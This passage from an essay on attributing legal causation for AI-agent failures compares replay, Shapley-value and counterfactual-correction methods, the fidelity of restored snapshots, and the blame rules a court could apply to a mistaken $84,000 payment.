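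Letting the agent decide a step again also has a side effect, which Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, identifies. Every later decision happens afresh too. Suppose the payment agent opens the invoice, reads the account number and drafts the transfer, and that it misreads this invoice 30% of the time:

| Restart from just before | Wrong drafts |
|---|---|
| Opening the invoice | 30% |
| Reading the account number | 30% |
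| Drafting the transfer | 100% |

The only reason opening the invoice seems to matter as much as misreading it is that restarting there gives the agent a second chance to read the number. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference, which here is reading the number.

This rule picks one step, so it cannot handle a harm that needed two steps. For such harms, Causal Agent Replay estimates a Shapley value for each step. A coalition S is a set of steps kept as they happened while the agent decides all the others again, and v(S) is how often the harm then follows. The program estimates the Shapley values by sampling random orders of the steps.

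Shah tried this on a small artificial model in which the harm needs two bad steps, and the figures imply that each goes bad with probability 0.30 when the agent decides it afresh. The probability of harm is then 0.09 if neither bad step is kept, 0.30 if one is kept, and 1 if both are. A step therefore adds 0.21 if it is kept first and 0.70 if it is kept second, an average of 0.455. The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step. Restarting from each step separately would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to far more than the whole harm.

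The method recovers the known answer in tests, but Shah has validated it only on artificial models. It also can't be used with real tools that have lasting effects. To repeat a bank transfer, for example, an expert would have to replace the bank with a simulation.

The method's baseline is a bigger problem for a court. Having the agent decide a step again compares its choice with its usual behaviour, and by that standard a car that never brakes at the junction would be excused. If the agent misreads every invoice written in the European style, each restart repeats the mistake, so the misreading seems to have had no effect.

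A court would want to substitute a correct reading instead. CausalFlow, a system by Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), does something similar. A language model writes up to three corrected versions of a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success, which makes this a but-for test for single steps. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. But on three of the four sets of tasks, it predicted the outcome of the corrected run without carrying it out, so those results are closer to a judge's opinion than to an experiment.

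### Is the restored moment the real one?

All of this depends on step 2, restoring the moment before the decision. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how that step can go wrong unnoticed. They saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of an AI model. A starting number called a seed determines the sequence of random numbers that software draws. They restored each snapshot into processes with the same seed as the live run and compared what happened next.

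The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when the tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20%. This was because the live run had already used part of the random sequence before the snapshot, while the copies started the sequence from its beginning. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position in the sequence, every copy matched the live run.

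An expert who shows a court five identical replays has therefore shown that the replays match each other, but not that they match the original run. The final results never differed in this experiment, because the script retried each call until it succeeded, so nobody yet knows how often the flaw would change a finding about responsibility.

Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with identical seeds, and none of the four pairs of answers matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Shen and colleagues tried to rebuild 94 runs command by command, dropping each run at its first mismatch, and restored 70. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates the question of which restored states are fit for analysis from the question of what caused the failure.

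Exact replay is necessary only for a claim about how a particular run would have ended. Estimating how often an agent would misread an invoice requires many runs from a faithful copy of the original starting point, but the runs need not be identical. Four errors in eight runs are consistent with an error rate from about 22% to 78%, while 50 errors in 100 runs narrow that range to between 40% and 60%.

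### One decisive step

Most of this research looks for a single cause of each failure. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) gives the usual definition of the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. This is the but-for test with a tie-breaking rule, so it has the same weaknesses as that test.

In the basic payments case, correcting either the draft or the approval would have saved the $84,000. Under the earliest-step rule, the decisive step is the agent's draft. Chen and colleagues use a different rule for TraceElephant. If a later participant had the job of catching a mistake, the decisive step is the one at which that participant failed to catch it. Here that step is the clerk's approval, so the two benchmarks would give opposite answers about the same transfer. Neither answer is complete, because both acts are causes under the NESS test.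 If the clerk and the agent had each released the money at the same moment, no single correction would have saved it, and by the usual definition there would be no decisive step.

Du and Chen found joint causes in 138 of 145 harmful incidents in their own multi-agent system, usually one agent that made an error and another that was supposed to catch it. They had designed the system to include this check, so the proportion is weak evidence about other systems, but many companies also add a reviewer to catch errors. Harms with more causes than were needed to produce them seem rarer. They made up 5.6% of the episodes in which infrastructure faults caused a loss in *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a study of simulated financial agents that follow fixed rules.

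Sometimes no single step stands out as the cause. In 30 of the 47 runs that Shen and colleagues studied, the agent's chance of success fell gradually over many steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, as in the case of the three agents and the misplaced comma, and argues that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together. A judge required to name a culprit will name one even in these cases. When Du and Chen gave language-model judges accidents that nobody had caused, the judges blamed someone every time, even though they were allowed to answer "none".

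Audita reports a degree of responsibility for each participant, based on Chockler and Halpern's measure. To handle preemption, it first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. Du and Chen prove that in incidents where no act cancels another, the result agrees with the NESS test about who was a cause. Audita made no errors on their simulated accidents, but Du and Chen derived the correct answers from much the same theory that Audita applies. The simulations therefore show that the program works, but not that the theory is right.

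Shen and colleagues also offer graded shares, dividing the blame according to how far each step lowered the chance of success. These shares add up to the whole loss, which makes them attractive to a court. Suppose a clerk normally catches three wrong drafts in four. The wrong draft lowers the chance of a correct payment from 100% to 75%, and the hasty approval lowers it to zero, so the approval accounts for three-quarters of the loss. But if the clerk never checks anything, the wrong draft alone lowers the chance to zero and the approval accounts for none of the loss. The measure works for finding where an agent went wrong, but it would assign the least blame to the most careless clerk.

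### The clerk cannot be restored

The firm cannot repeat the approval under the same conditions, because the clerk now knows what happened. It could plant wrong drafts among other clerks' work, or count how many this clerk had caught before. Either method would show how often wrong drafts are caught, but not what this clerk would have done that afternoon.

This limits replays of mixed systems too. If the agent drafts a different transfer on the second run, the clerk's recorded approval does not apply to it, and somebody has to supply a new one.

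Because the law's baseline is careful conduct, a court need not predict how this particular clerk would have behaved. It can use the invoice and the screen to establish what a careful comparison of the two account numbers would have revealed. It is harder to establish how a person would have reacted if someone else had acted differently, such as whether the clerk would have stopped if the software had displayed a warning, or whether McGee would have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Some American courts presume that a user would have heeded an adequate warning unless the defendant shows otherwise, so the defendant loses on that issue when nobody can know.

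The developer's choices fall in between. Nobody will retrain a large model for a lawsuit over $84,000, but an expert can take the stored model and run the tests that the company skipped. If those tests quickly expose the misreading, that is good evidence that proper testing would have prevented the wrong draft.

In the payments case, the court needs only two scenarios and can establish both fairly well if the companies have kept the exact version of the model, its settings, the invoice as the agent received it, and the replies from its tools. An exact replay also requires the state of the random sequence. A language model's opinion about the transcript can help an expert decide which steps to test, but it should not count as proof of causation.

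The software company and the firm hold nearly all of this material, and the client holds almost none. Courts faced a similar imbalance when two pipelines leaked into one lake, and they made the operators prove their own shares of the damage or pay for all of it. The same rule would suit a company that has deleted the version of the model that misread the invoice, because the company could have kept the evidence cheaply and the client had no way to keep it.
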